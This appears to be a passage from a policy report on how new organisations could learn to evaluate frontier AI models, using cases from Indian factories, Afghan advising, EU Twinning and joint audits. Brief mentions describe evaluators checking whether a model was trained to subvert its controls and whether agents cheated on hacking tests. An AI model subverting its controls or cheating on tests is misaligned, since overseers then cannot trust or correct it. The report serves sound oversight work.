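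METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could redact anything that was not public. METR published its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on AI agents inside four developers, reported no important redactions beyond those noted in the text. The later review covered a subject that was commercially much more sensitive.

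Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster and so increase the risk that worries METR. He also said that the review was separate from the embedded programme, so the review's broad redaction rights do not show how Anthropic will treat the six METR staff.

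McCandlish's argument is plausible, but outsiders cannot test it without seeing what he removed. They have to rely on METR's judgement, which they can do because METR has published many detailed evaluations. A firm that had never published one would be asking readers to trust its conclusion without evidence or a track record.

### Lost access and leaks

An evaluator that needs a developer's permission to work has a reason to stay on good terms with that developer. CNA reported in October that researchers and evaluators were worried the leading companies could use their control over sensitive information to influence reviews.

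METR's history with Anthropic is some evidence against this worry. In May, METR (2026) published a review that found that one of Anthropic's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, METR thought the report's staff survey was too small and its questions too coarse to provide much evidence about the level of risk. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than any other evaluator. Apollo has also complained publicly about the limits of its OpenAI pilot. But METR and Apollo are well known, so a company that shut them out would attract attention, whereas it could quietly drop an unknown firm at the end of a contract.

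Reuters reported that developers fear evaluators could carry proprietary information to rivals. The concern is reasonable because METR has agreed to work inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. One response is to give evaluators company devices and escorts. Evaluators also take precautions. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename.

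A new organisation would need rules like these before a developer let it in. Consultancies and audit firms may find this easier than a university department would. The same rules would limit what a trainee could pass on to colleagues after a placement. A new team would probably learn more from the 61-page report on OpenAI's monitoring than from the public summary, but it cannot read the full report.

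### Learning from the company under assessment

It is risky to let a developer's staff train the newcomers who will assess its models, because newcomers cannot compare what they are told with what they have seen at other companies, as an experienced team can. The staff do know the models better than anyone, and every embedded evaluator needs some instruction from the host, if only to find the right database.

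If Anthropic or OpenAI taught an audit firm how to judge whether the company's monitoring of agents is adequate, the firm would learn the company's definition of a serious incident, its tools for finding one and its view of how many missed alarms are tolerable. Even if everyone acted in good faith, the auditors would probably overlook any type of failure the company had overlooked, and their report would appear to be independent confirmation that the monitoring was adequate.

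Inexperience also weakens a newcomer's position before the work starts. Von Arx had an idea of what an evaluator might find in Slack, so she noticed that access to it was missing. Apollo insisted on the right to explain the limits of its work. A firm on its first assignment might accept a list of approved interviewees as normal, especially if the developer was paying for both the training and the assessment and could withhold the next contract.

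It would be safer for newcomers to learn elicitation, transcript reading and red-teaming from a government institute or another third-party evaluator, using models from several developers. The developer would then teach only what is specific to its own systems. Someone with experience of other companies should also read the access agreement before the newcomer signs it, and check whether the test plan leaves out anything because the developer steered the team away from it.

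## Expert placements and joint deployment in other fields

The public accounts of the 2026 placements inside AI companies do not record what anyone learned. In other fields, experts have worked inside less experienced organisations for decades, and researchers have sometimes returned years later to see what had lasted. The best evidence comes from Indian textile mills, where economists assigned expert help at random. The US programme to advise Afghan forces, the EU's Twinning programme for civil servants and company audits shared between two firms have longer histories but provide weaker evidence.

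### Consultants in Indian weaving plants

In 2008 economists hired a leading international management consultancy to work with cotton-weaving firms near Mumbai. *Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2018) describes 28 plants belonging to 17 family-owned firms, which had about 270 employees each and had been in business for 20 years on average. The firms knew how to weave but made little use of their own records. Before the project, 93% of the plants chosen for full treatment recorded quality defects, but only 29% monitored them daily or by type, and none had a standard way of analysing the records and acting on them.

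The consultants worked from a list of 38 practices standard in American, European and Japanese factories, covering matters such as maintenance, stock and staff incentives. They spent a month in each experimental plant, including the control plants, and left a detailed analysis with recommendations. In the treatment plants they stayed four more months, putting the practices into effect with the managers and adjusting them until employees could carry them out routinely. The trial therefore measures what those four months added to a thorough review and good advice. A new evaluation team faces much the same choice between advice alone and advice followed by hands-on help when it decides how much to ask of a partner.

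Advice alone led the control plants to increase their use of the listed practices by 12 percentage points, or between four and five practices each, while other plants around Mumbai did not change on average. The treatment plants gained about 38 points, or 14 practices each. Many directors were sceptical at first, so the consultants often began with the easiest changes in one part of a factory and moved on to harder ones once results appeared.

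In *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues estimated that the new practices raised productivity by 17% in the first year, and concluded that the firms had not adopted them earlier mainly because they lacked information. In the later paper, the estimated extra profit is about $325,000 per plant per year, a 130% return on the market price of the consulting. That implies a price of roughly $250,000 per plant, which the firms did not have to pay.

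#### What the plants kept

The economists returned in 2017 with the same senior consultants, and all 17 firms agreed to take part, although one was closing after its owner's death. The treatment plants had increased their use of the 38 practices from 25% to 60% during the project, but by 2017 it had fallen to 46%, a loss of 40% of the improvement. The control plants had gone from 28% to 40% and then fell to 32%, losing about two-thirds of their improvement. The estimated effect of the extra four months was about 20 percentage points, almost the same as in 2011.

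In the published version, Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) say that the treatment plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, though the net loss was smaller because the plants had also taken up a few new ones. The plants still kept more than the consultants and economists had predicted before the return visit. People at one leading consultancy used to assume that such changes lasted about three years.

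Changes of plant manager accounted for well over half of the practices dropped in the treatment plants. Directors also dropped practices when other business left them less time for the plant, or when they decided a practice was not worth the trouble. The practices dropped most often were tasks that needed a manager's attention every day, such as meetings about defects, and wall displays of written procedures. Fourteen practices survived in every plant that had adopted them. Several of these, including preventive maintenance and systematic recording of defects, had produced early improvements that managers could see.

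The directors also copied practices to their other plants, where the consultants had never worked. By 2017 those plants used about as many of the practices as the plants the consultants had helped. Few practices spread to other firms in the study. An organisation with several evaluation teams might therefore need outside help for only one of them, provided someone in charge of all the teams takes an interest.

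Bloom and colleagues had too little money to measure productivity directly in 2017, so they used the number of looms per worker to estimate that output per worker was about 35% higher in the treated firms than in the control group. The treated firms had also hired more consultants at their own expense and improved their marketing, which the project had not covered. With only 17 firms, chance could have affected all of these figures. The economists also did not assign changes of manager at random, so plants that lost their manager may have had other problems.

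The trial is good evidence that practical help can change an organisation for years, but managers in weaving plants get quicker feedback than AI evaluators do. A manager who starts to service the looms will see fewer breakdowns, while an evaluator whose work has gone wrong may get no sign of it, unlike Collins's laser builders. Organisations may therefore stop reading transcripts carefully, just as the plants gave up daily defect meetings but kept up maintenance.

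### Advising the Afghan army and police

The American effort to build an Afghan army and police force was far larger, and it failed. The main public record comes from the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), a watchdog that Congress created in 2008. According to SIGAR's *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023), the United States allocated nearly $90 billion to forces that were supposed to eventually defend the country on their own. They collapsed in August 2021, during the American withdrawal.

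#### Short tours and poor matches

Advisers in Afghanistan usually served for a year or less. SIGAR's *Staffing the Mission* (2024), which draws on interviews with people who worked there, reports that new advisers needed several months to earn their Afghan colleagues' trust, which often left only six to nine months of effective work. Eight National Guard units in succession were responsible for training the Afghan army between 2003 and 2009. John Sopko, then the inspector general, said that the United States had fought 18 one-year wars in Afghanistan, and that 36 might be a better count because many people had stayed for only six months (Military Times, *Watchdog finds no single entity completely in charge of supervising security assistance*, 2019).

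Advisers to the Afghan police often had little or no contact with their predecessors or successors. New units tended to prefer their own procedures, and Afghan officers could hear advice that contradicted their last adviser's. Coalition staff called the resulting weariness "mentor fatigue". Poor handovers also wasted money. In 2013 newly arrived staff asked for $195.2 million of specialised trucks, unaware that their predecessors had already obtained approval for an identical order. They bought the trucks, which the Afghan government did not need.

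Many advisers had the wrong experience for the job. In 2005 the Department of Defense took over Afghan police training from the State Department, and it often sent soldiers who had never done police work. Some watched television series such as "Cops" to pick up the basics. In 2009 the military estimated it needed 635 police mentoring teams but had enough people for only 90. Senior advisers in the ministries were often no better prepared. American officers tried to give the defence ministry a budgeting system modelled on one that handles more than half a trillion dollars, although the ministry's budget was about the size of a big-city school district's.

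The Department of Defense tried to improve matters in 2009 with a programme called AFPAK Hands. Its members received 16 weeks of language training and served two one-year tours in Afghanistan, with a related job in the United States between them. But the programme did not teach them how to advise, and one former member compared the way they were assigned to posts to throwing darts at a board. The armed services disliked lending good officers, and serving in the programme hurt officers' careers. A separate scheme for civilian experts offered thorough preparation and longer tours, but these experts never made up more than 15% of the advisory mission.

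Longer tours might not have solved the problem, a question SIGAR leaves open. A handful of civilians spent seven years or more advising NATO's headquarters in Kabul, but according to the security analyst Jonathan Schroden, nobody gave them any authority or listened to them. Commanders who had two years to show results saw their warnings as pessimism.

#### Help that replaced practice

American troops were far better at fighting than the Afghan forces they were advising, and commanders needed victories before they could send troops home. The Americans therefore often led missions or supplied the air support, medical evacuation, logistics and intelligence. This made a mission more likely to succeed but gave Afghan units less experience of working alone. A new evaluation team could lose experience in the same way if its partner takes over every difficult run to meet a deadline.

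The United States had modelled the Afghan forces on its own military, which made them even more dependent. Nobody expected the Afghan air force to manage without help before 2030, but in May 2021 the United States withdrew the contractors who maintained the Afghan aircraft on site. Fewer aircraft could then fly, and ground units that depended on them for supplies complained that they were running out of ammunition, food and water.

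Progress reports gave little warning. SIGAR found that the military mostly measured inputs and outputs, such as equipment and trained soldiers, and changed its assessment methods five times during the troop surge. The highest rating that Afghan units received during the American handover was "independent with advisors", which was not the stated goal. One senior official said each new American unit called its task difficult on arrival, reported progress halfway through and declared success before leaving, after which its replacement called the task difficult again.

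Nobody was in a position to correct this. SIGAR concluded in its 2019 review that no single person, agency, military service or country had ultimate responsibility for developing the Afghan forces. The coalition's temporary commands shared the job, and their staff changed constantly.

These reports cannot show how much the poor advising contributed to the collapse, because they have no comparison group and SIGAR also blames corruption, the 2020 agreement between the United States and the Taliban, and President Ghani's frequent changes of commanders. The Departments of Defense and State denied SIGAR access to their staff for the 2023 report, and Defense disputed some of its conclusions. In SIGAR's *Final Report* (2025), many former senior officials and other participants concluded that the American goals might have been unachievable.

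That is also the main reason for caution about applying the case to AI. Advisers in Afghanistan were trying to build national institutions during a war, while an experienced evaluator would be helping a small team that has volunteered to learn. But even in peacetime, any organisation that replaces its experts without a proper handover can expect errors like the one in Afghanistan, where officers bought the same trucks twice. SIGAR recommends that departing staff write detailed exit memos for their successors and store them in a searchable database.

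### EU Twinning

The European Commission started Twinning in 1998, when several countries, mostly in central and eastern Europe, were preparing to join the EU. They had to apply a large body of EU law, on subjects from customs to food safety, and many of their ministries had never done anything similar. The Commission later extended the scheme to neighbouring countries in eastern Europe and around the Mediterranean.

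In a standard EU twinning project, an official from a member state moves to the partner country's administration for at least a year as the resident twinning adviser. The adviser stays on the home administration's payroll and works every day with a named local counterpart. Other officials from the member state visit for shorter periods for particular tasks, such as training food inspectors. Each side also appoints a senior official to lead the project. The EU covers most of the cost.

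In a Twinning project, the two administrations agree at the start on "mandatory results", such as an inspection service that works to EU rules, and both commit to achieving them. A consultancy contract, by contrast, might require only a report or a training course. The partner country in a Twinning project also has to supply staff and may have to change its laws. Sharing responsibility keeps both sides engaged, but it could tempt an adviser facing a deadline to draft a regulation alone instead of teaching the counterpart to do it.

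The European Court of Auditors, which checks the EU's spending, examined the scheme in a 2003 special report. It broadly supported the idea and found that projects had helped candidate countries make progress, but many partner administrations could not yet apply EU law fully when their projects ended. The auditors thought the Commission had expected too much in the time available. They also criticised slow preparation and complicated payment rules. The delays affected learning as well as budgets, since a ministry's needs and staff could change before the adviser arrived.

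Evaluations for the Commission have generally been more positive about what projects delivered by the end than about how much of it lasted. Staff turnover is a recurrent concern, because a ministry can lose the people an adviser has trained when private employers offer better pay or a new government replaces senior officials. An evaluation published in 2011 compared Twinning with ordinary technical assistance from consultants and broadly concluded that Twinning suited administrations that already had enough capable staff and wanted to learn how another government applies a particular law. Consultants were more suitable for urgent work or for jobs the partner could not yet define. The finding about Twinning fits Cohen and Levinthal's argument that organisations need some related knowledge before they can absorb more.

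All of this evidence comes from audits and case reviews. Nobody assigned advisers to ministries at random, and the countries preparing for membership had to reform their administrations with or without Twinning, so the scheme should not be credited with everything those ministries could do when their countries joined.

AI evaluation also lacks the settled methods that helped Twinning. A German or Danish customs official could show a new colleague a system that had worked for years, under rules that both countries would have to follow. A new AI institute's partner may have to replace its own methods before the placement ends. Twinning's candidate countries expected EU membership as a reward, and a new AI institute has nothing comparable. It would still be easy to copy the scheme's basic arrangement of a resident expert, a named counterpart and agreed results.

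### Joint and shared audits

Two audit firms can examine the same company in a joint audit or a shared audit, and neither arrangement formally makes one firm the other's teacher. In a joint audit, the firms divide the work, review each other's part and sign one opinion, for which both are responsible. In a shared audit, a second firm audits some of a group's subsidiaries, while the main auditor signs the opinion on the whole group and is solely responsible for it.

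France has required listed companies to have two auditors since the 1960s. Since the 1980s, it has required the same of other companies that publish consolidated accounts, which combine the results of a parent company and its subsidiaries. French rules call for a balanced division of the work between the two auditors. A company can choose two of the Big Four firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), or one of them and a smaller firm. Denmark required joint audits of listed companies from 1930 until the start of 2005, and most companies then dropped the second auditor.

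#### Quality and cost

Researchers cannot observe the quality of an audit directly, so they usually infer it from the company's accounts. A common measure is abnormal accruals, the part of reported profit that the company's cash flows and normal business do not seem to explain. Large ones may mean that managers have overstated profit and the auditors have allowed it. In a 2009 study of French companies, Francis, Richard and Vanstraelen found smaller profit-raising accruals where at least one of the two auditors was a Big Four firm, and smaller still where both were. The results offer some guidance on which auditors to pair, but they cannot show that two auditors are better than one, because every company in the study had two.

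Denmark offers a better test because its law changed in 2005. Holm and Thinggaard studied Danish companies before and after the change and found no general difference in quality between joint and single audits. Companies that switched to one auditor paid lower fees in the short term, but only if one of their two auditors had previously done most of the work. A 2016 comparison by André and colleagues found higher audit fees in France than in Britain and Italy, but no clear evidence of better accounts.

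The Danish results are closer to causal evidence than the French ones, but companies could choose after 2005 whether to keep two auditors, and those that did may have differed from the rest. Together, the studies suggest that a second auditor adds cost and does not reliably improve the accounts. In theory, it could make them worse, because if both firms are responsible for the opinion, each may do less checking in the hope that the other will find any problem.

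Joint audits may still benefit smaller firms. They have helped firms outside the Big Four, of which Mazars (now Forvis Mazars) is the best known, to stay in the market for large French clients. A firm that spends years auditing half of a multinational company gets practice that it could not get from a course. However, the studies measured fees and accounts, and do not seem to have tested whether the smaller firm could later audit such a company alone.

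#### The British proposal

Britain considered joint audits mainly because the Big Four audited nearly all of its 350 largest listed companies. In 2019 the Competition and Markets Authority recommended them, with at least one auditor from outside the Big Four. The government preferred a milder version, and in a March 2021 white paper it proposed "managed shared audits", in which large companies would give a smaller firm a meaningful part of the audit work on their subsidiaries. The smaller firm would gain experience of large clients, and the Big Four auditor would remain responsible for the group audit opinion.

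The proposal does not seem to have become law, so there are no results yet. Its main attraction is that a smaller firm could make beginner's mistakes on one subsidiary without putting the whole audit at risk. But the group auditor would still decide which risks matter across the company and whether the evidence is sufficient, so the smaller firm could audit subsidiaries for years without practising those decisions. Similarly, some members of the joint testing exercises marked answers without running a test.

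Joint audits also differ from AI evaluation in that both firms already employ qualified accountants who follow the same published standards. The smaller firm mainly lacks experience with large audits, whereas a new AI evaluator may never have completed an evaluation. If it shared a contract with METR, for example, it might have to leave most of the difficult work to METR, and its signature on the report would then be little evidence of its own skill.

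### Comparing the cases

| Case | Length of contact | Who answered for the result | Turnover | When the experts left | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian plants | Five months in treatment plants, one in control plants | The firms' own directors and managers | New plant managers often dropped practices | About 60% of the improvement remained after six years | Randomised trial with 17 firms |
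| Afghan forces | Usually a year or less per adviser, for almost 20 years | Nobody had overall responsibility | Constant among advisers, frequent among Afghan commanders | The forces collapsed during the withdrawal | Case reports |
| EU Twinning | At least a year for the resident adviser | Both administrations | Partner ministries lost trained staff | Agreed results mostly in place, with less certainty about what lasted | Audits and case reviews |
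| Joint audits | Often several years | Both firms | Little studied | In Denmark, quality did not clearly change | Comparisons of companies, including before and after a change in the law |
| Managed shared audits | Not tried | The group auditor | Not tried | Not tried | Proposal only |

The total time experts spend with an organisation seems to be a poor predictor of how much it retains after they leave. Five months of expert help changed the management of an Indian plant for years, while almost two decades of advising did not leave Afghanistan with forces that could fight alone. The tasks were too different for this comparison to support short placements. But in India the same team stayed with a plant until the new routines worked, whereas advisers in Afghanistan rotated on a schedule unrelated to what their partners could do.

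The effect of responsibility is hard to separate from the other differences between the cases. The Indian directors owned their firms and received the profits, so they had a reason to keep whatever worked. An Afghan commander could not keep the aircraft flying after the contractors left, even if he felt responsible for them. Formal responsibility probably helps only if the organisation also has the staff, money and equipment to act on it.

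Staff turnover at the new organisation may matter as much as turnover among the experts. An experienced partner can promise to send the same evaluator for a year, but it cannot stop the new organisation's research lead from resigning. The Indian plants lost practices when one manager left, even though the consultants had written the procedures down. This suggests that a second person should learn to run the work before the experts leave, though Bloom and colleagues did not test that remedy.

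## How to run a training rotation with an experienced partner

A training rotation is a fixed-term placement in which less experienced staff do real evaluation work beside experienced colleagues. Governments have talked about exchanging AI evaluators since 2024, but no public agreement seems to set the length of a placement or how much time a mentor must give. A new organisation and its partner would have to agree on those terms themselves.

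### What governments have agreed

In 2024 the British and American institutes agreed only to "explore personnel exchanges" (UK government, *Collaboration on the safety of AI*, 2024). Britain and Canada promised measures to make secondments easier (UK government, *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership*, 2024), yet more than two years later the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) still described them as exploring staff exchanges. A few people may have moved without an announcement, but the wording suggests that no regular scheme existed.

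The fullest published terms are in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026). It allows staff exchanges between the two countries' institutes and between non-governmental organisations. Each government pays its own costs, and the memorandum does not authorise either to share classified information. The two sides had 30 days to name the officials in charge and 180 days to agree a workplan, so planning could take as long as a six-month rotation.

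Britain and Australia signed an agreement in May 2026 that would "open the door to staff exchanges", according to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. A rotation could help most in a pairing like this, because Australia was still setting up its institute. However, the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) does not mention exchanges. Other new partnerships, including the one described in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding* (2026), concentrate on sharing information and methods.

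Researchers had suggested exchanges before the international network first met. CSIS thought exchanges could be one of the first forms of cooperation because they are relatively inexpensive. In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) proposed rotating posts in a secretariat that would organise meetings and pass on information. They also suggested that working groups could admit observers who want to develop expertise, which is closer to training. They expected some institutes would prefer not to share techniques for eliciting a model's abilities. Elicitation is one of the skills a trainee most needs to learn from a colleague, so a new organisation should ask whether the host will teach it before agreeing to a rotation.

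### Who should travel

Trainees can go to the experienced partner, where they see several evaluators make decisions and hear them disagree. If the cybersecurity agency with the hospital problem sent an engineer earning £110,000 and a security engineer earning £90,000 for six months, their salaries would cost £100,000 over that time, and a third of its team would be away. If two of the partner's evaluators each spent 30% of their week mentoring, the partner would lose 0.3 of a person-year, or £43,500 at AISI's top advertised salary. The arrangement suits an organisation that expects to test models regularly and whose staff have already practised on harmless tasks.

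Alternatively, an expert can come to the agency, as the consultants did in the Indian weaving plants. The expert would see the agency's own machines and the questions its minister asks, and could work with all six staff. But the partner would lose all of an experienced person's time, half a person-year in total, and the agency would learn only one evaluator's habits. A visit makes sense when the agency has a test to run and cannot spare anyone, or when its staff cannot get clearance to enter the partner's offices.

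Most published schemes bring experts in. *Senior Research Engineer*, an early job advert from AISI when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, asked for at least four days a week for at least six months and offered to take people on secondment. Tech Monitor describes Expert Exchange, which brought people from the private sector and elsewhere into the department that then housed AISI. Horton (2025), in *Meta funds $1 million search for AI talent to boost UK government*, describes a fellowship in which AI experts spend 12 months building tools for the public sector. Meta funds it through the Alan Turing Institute, and similar funding would be awkward for a team that might have to test Meta's models. Such a scheme can give a government useful software without making its permanent staff any better at writing it, so a visiting evaluator should have a named local counterpart, as in the EU's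 Twinning projects.

In a third arrangement, a mixed team from both organisations goes to an AI developer. Staff from an audit firm could learn how to ask for records and recognise what is missing from them. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes METR's proposed way of investigating incidents, which includes reading transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour. Auditors could help with the interviews from the first week while they learn to read transcripts. Accenture and Faculty might later work this way at Anthropic, although they have not published a training plan.

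A mixed team needs three organisations to agree on confidentiality, and the developer may offer little access to a team that includes beginners. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers can run only narrow investigations and need approval to publish, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Mixed teams are therefore better for people who have already completed an evaluation elsewhere.

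### A six-month rotation, step by step

The design below is an untested proposal, and the number of weeks for each step is a judgement. The cybersecurity agency sends two people to an experienced government institute for 22 weeks, and they then spend another four weeks repeating an evaluation back at the agency.

#### Choosing and preparing the pair

The agency should send two people because the Indian plants often dropped new practices when a single manager left. If each trainee had a 20% chance of resigning within a year, an agency that sent one person would have a 20% chance of losing the skills it paid for. If it sent two people whose decisions were unrelated, the chance of losing both would be 4%. Friends may well leave together, so the real figure could be higher.

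An evaluation engineer and the security engineer would make a good pair, provided each learns enough of the other's job to cover an absence. Both should want to stay at the agency. They should also be willing to argue with a more experienced person, since a trainee who never asks why the host rejected a score will learn little that isn't in the manual.

Before they leave, the two staff members should reproduce a published benchmark score, run some harmless agent tasks and practise stopping a run. Cohen and Levinthal's work on related knowledge suggests that this preparation will help them learn more from the placement. Meanwhile, their colleagues at home can write hospital tasks for the pair to use in the fourth month. The agency should ask for help with a test it actually needs, just as the Kenyan mentors dealt with each woman's current problems.

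#### Vetting and confidentiality

The agency should start vetting before it fixes the dates, and ask the host which rooms, models and records a trainee without full clearance may see. If the host says "almost none", the agency would do better to invite an expert instead.

Confidentiality terms can also defeat the purpose of a rotation. Under the Australia–Canada memorandum, each side is expected to treat material from the other, including anything said aloud, as confidential. The exceptions are information that is already public, that the recipient already had or obtained independently, or that the other side has agreed in writing to release. If a rotation used these terms unchanged, a trainee might need written permission to tell a colleague about a better prompt she had heard about in conversation.

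A rotation agreement should list what the two trainees may take home, such as test software, checklists and general lessons about elicitation. The host could have ten working days to object to anything else. The host would keep dangerous test questions, developers' secrets and the names of unreleased models. If it withholds something, the trainees should be able to tell their employer what kind of material is missing and how that limits what they learned, much as METR can publicly question Anthropic's redactions. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources leaves intellectual property to separate agreements, so the rotation agreement also has to specify who owns the tasks and code the trainees write.

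#### Weeks 1 to 4: observing

The pair join an evaluation already in progress and attend its meetings. Before a mentor decides whether to retry a failed run or stop elicitation, each trainee writes down what they would do and why. The trainees and the mentor then compare answers. This copies the joint testing exercises, in which the teams learned where to look from a gap between two scores. It may also bring out details that the mentor would not have thought to mention. The laser builders often left out such details.

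Four weeks should be enough for trainees to see several such decisions. A longer period would leave them less time to make their own, which is how most learning in field epidemiology happens.

#### Weeks 5 to 12: doing part of an evaluation

Next, the host gives the pair a clearly defined part of the evaluation. Apollo's assignment at OpenAI shows how an evaluator can divide a large question. Mowshowitz quotes the four claims Apollo will assess, including that training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its controls. In a hacking test, the pair might take responsibility for ten tasks, from checking the network to deciding which apparent successes were cheating.

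A mentor reviews the trainees' decisions twice a week and checks everything that will go into the host's report. The mentor should stop a dangerous run at once but otherwise let the trainees finish before correcting them. A busy mentor will be tempted to take over the day before a deadline, much as American troops in Afghanistan often led missions that Afghan units needed to practise leading.

#### Weeks 13 to 20: leading under supervision

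The pair now lead a small evaluation from the first conversation with the client to the final report. They test a publicly available model on 50 of the agency's own hospital tasks, so that they can take the complete transcripts home. The engineer leads while the security engineer handles containment, and they swap roles for a second, shorter test.

The mentor remains responsible for safety and must approve the network before any agent runs. The mentor asks for reasons on questions of method but lets the pair choose. The host also runs the same 50 tasks, with five attempts at each, and keeps its score secret until the trainees have recorded theirs.

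#### Weeks 21 and 22: sign-off

An experienced evaluator who did not mentor the two trainees decides what they can do without supervision, partly by giving them tests whose answers the host already knows. Mentors may find it hard to fail someone they have worked beside for five months, particularly if the trainee's employer has paid for the placement.

The sign-off should name a type of work, such as offline hacking tests on public models. It should not cover biological tests or unreleased models if the trainees have not worked on them. If only one of the two trainees passes, the agency can still go ahead with their return, but it should ask the host to keep checking important decisions.

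#### Weeks 23 to 26: repeating the evaluation at home

The pair repeat the hospital evaluation on the agency's computers, with the second evaluation engineer beside them. Suppose the host's set-up solved 22 of the 50 tasks and the agency's solves 15. The tasks are the same, so they cannot explain the difference. Some of it may be chance, which five attempts at each task would reduce, and the rest probably comes from the tools, the prompts or an unrecorded setting. The agency and the host can compare transcripts for the tasks where their results differ.

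The agency should have its computing ready before the pair return. A partner could help with this, as in Britain's 2024 agreement with Canada, under which AISI was to share its priority access to British research computers for joint work, according to the UK government. After the four weeks, a mentor should go through a recent transcript with the agency every month for at least a year. In Kenya, the gain in profits from mentoring had disappeared after twelve months, and by then most of the mentoring pairs had stopped meeting.

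### How fast a field could grow

Suppose a group of organisations has E experienced evaluators. In each half-year, a share m of them mentor one trainee each, 80% of the trainees qualify, and 10% of the experienced staff leave. The total at the start of the next half-year is

E × (0.9 + 0.8m)

The 0.9 represents the people who stay, and 0.8m represents the newly qualified. The table starts with 20 experienced people and assumes that mentoring takes 30% of a mentor's time. It gives evaluation work in full-time equivalents.

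| Share who mentor | Experienced people after six months | After a year | Evaluation work, first half-year | Evaluation work, second half-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 16 | 20.0 | 18.0 |
| One in eight | 20 | 20 | 19.3 | 19.3 |
| One in four | 22 | 24 | 18.5 | 20.4 |
| All | 34 | 58 | 14.0 | 23.8 |

One in eight evaluators has to mentor just to replace the people who leave. If everyone mentors, the group nearly triples in a year, but in the first six months it loses the work of six full-time evaluators out of 20. It makes up nearly all of that work in the second six months, for a yearly total of 18.9 person-years, compared with 19.0 if nobody mentors and 19.4 if a quarter do. On these assumptions, rapid training barely reduces the year's evaluation work, but it would leave the group short-staffed if the most dangerous model of the year came out in the first six months.

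The figure of 58 depends on graduates being able to mentor as soon as they qualify. If they first need another six months of practice, the total after a year is 45. The slower plan's total drops only from 24 to 23, because it needs so few mentors.

New mentors' confidence may be a poor measure of how much they have learned. The UK government's *Evaluation Academy* (2025) describes a scheme outside AI that taught civil service analysts to train others in policy evaluation. Compared with a control group, participants became more confident about teaching by about one point on a five-point scale, and gained an average of eight more contacts in their field. They also did better on questions about evaluation methods, but the difference was not statistically significant. The *Evaluation Academy Final Evaluation Report* explains that many already knew the subject fairly well.

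The formula also assumes that methods stay current. If a further 10% of experienced evaluators fell out of date each half-year and stopped counting, having a quarter of the staff mentor would only keep the total at 20. Departures may also be higher than 10%. AISI has asked some recruits to stay for at least 24 months. If everyone stayed exactly that long, about a quarter would leave every half-year, and nearly a third would have to mentor to keep the group from shrinking. The 80% pass rate is also an assumption, since no organisation has published one for a rotation.

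The formula counts everyone in the group, including trainees who will return to their own organisations. A host that started with 20 people and recruited nobody would have about 16 after a year, however well it taught. It therefore needs another reason to take part, such as payment, help with its work during the placement, or knowledge it lacks. The agency's specialist in hospital networks might be worth more to the host than a fee. The laser builders also preferred to help people who had something to offer.

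### What breaks a rotation

The host may have no real work for the trainees when they arrive, because even AISI can lose access to new models. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* mentions reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. AISI wrote in September 2026 that no organisation outside the US had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. The minister has since said that AISI is testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

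A rotation agreement should therefore name a back-up evaluation on a model that anyone can download. The network's joint exercises have shown that institutes can do useful work on such models, though trainees would not experience the time pressure and secrecy of a pre-release test.

Security clearance can delay the start of a rotation or keep trainees out of the most important meetings. Starting vetting early helps with delays, but not with trainees who lack the years of residence that the higher British clearance levels usually require. In that case, the agency could choose another trainee, restrict the placement to unclassified work or ask an expert to visit instead. All three are feasible, because the joint exercises relied on public benchmarks and outside experts already work in government. Nobody seems to have published how long vetting delays evaluators or how much uncleared trainees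 miss.

A host that has watched a good trainee for five months may offer them a job. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, warn of the related risk that assessors will later take jobs at companies they have assessed, but do not say how often this happens. This is a particular risk when a mixed team works at a developer, because AI companies pay much more than governments.

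The agency should keep paying the trainees and agree with them beforehand what job they will return to. It can also ask the host to repay the cost of the placement if the host hires a trainee within a year. A flat promise by the host not to hire trainees could be unfair to them and may break competition law in some countries, so a lawyer should review the wording. The evidence for these measures is weak. EU advisers in Twinning projects stay on their home payroll, and most graduates of field epidemiology programmes remain in public health, but neither fact shows that a contract kept them there.

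Mentors may have no time to teach. In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then the UK's technology secretary, said that many other countries were extremely interested in learning from AISI, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). AISI could not take two trainees from each country without cutting back its own testing, and some of its staff have reportedly been off sick with stress. The host should cut each mentor's other work by 30% before the trainees arrive, and refuse the rotation if it cannot. The agency can offer to pay for the mentors' time, but under an agreement like Australia's with Canada it would need a separate contract, because that agreement gives neither side a basis for funding the other.

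The teacher-coaching studies moderately support keeping a programme small, because coaching had larger effects in programmes with fewer teachers. They do not support the figure of 30%, because the number of coaching hours made no detectable difference. The host could record how much time its mentors spend and adjust the figure for the next pair.

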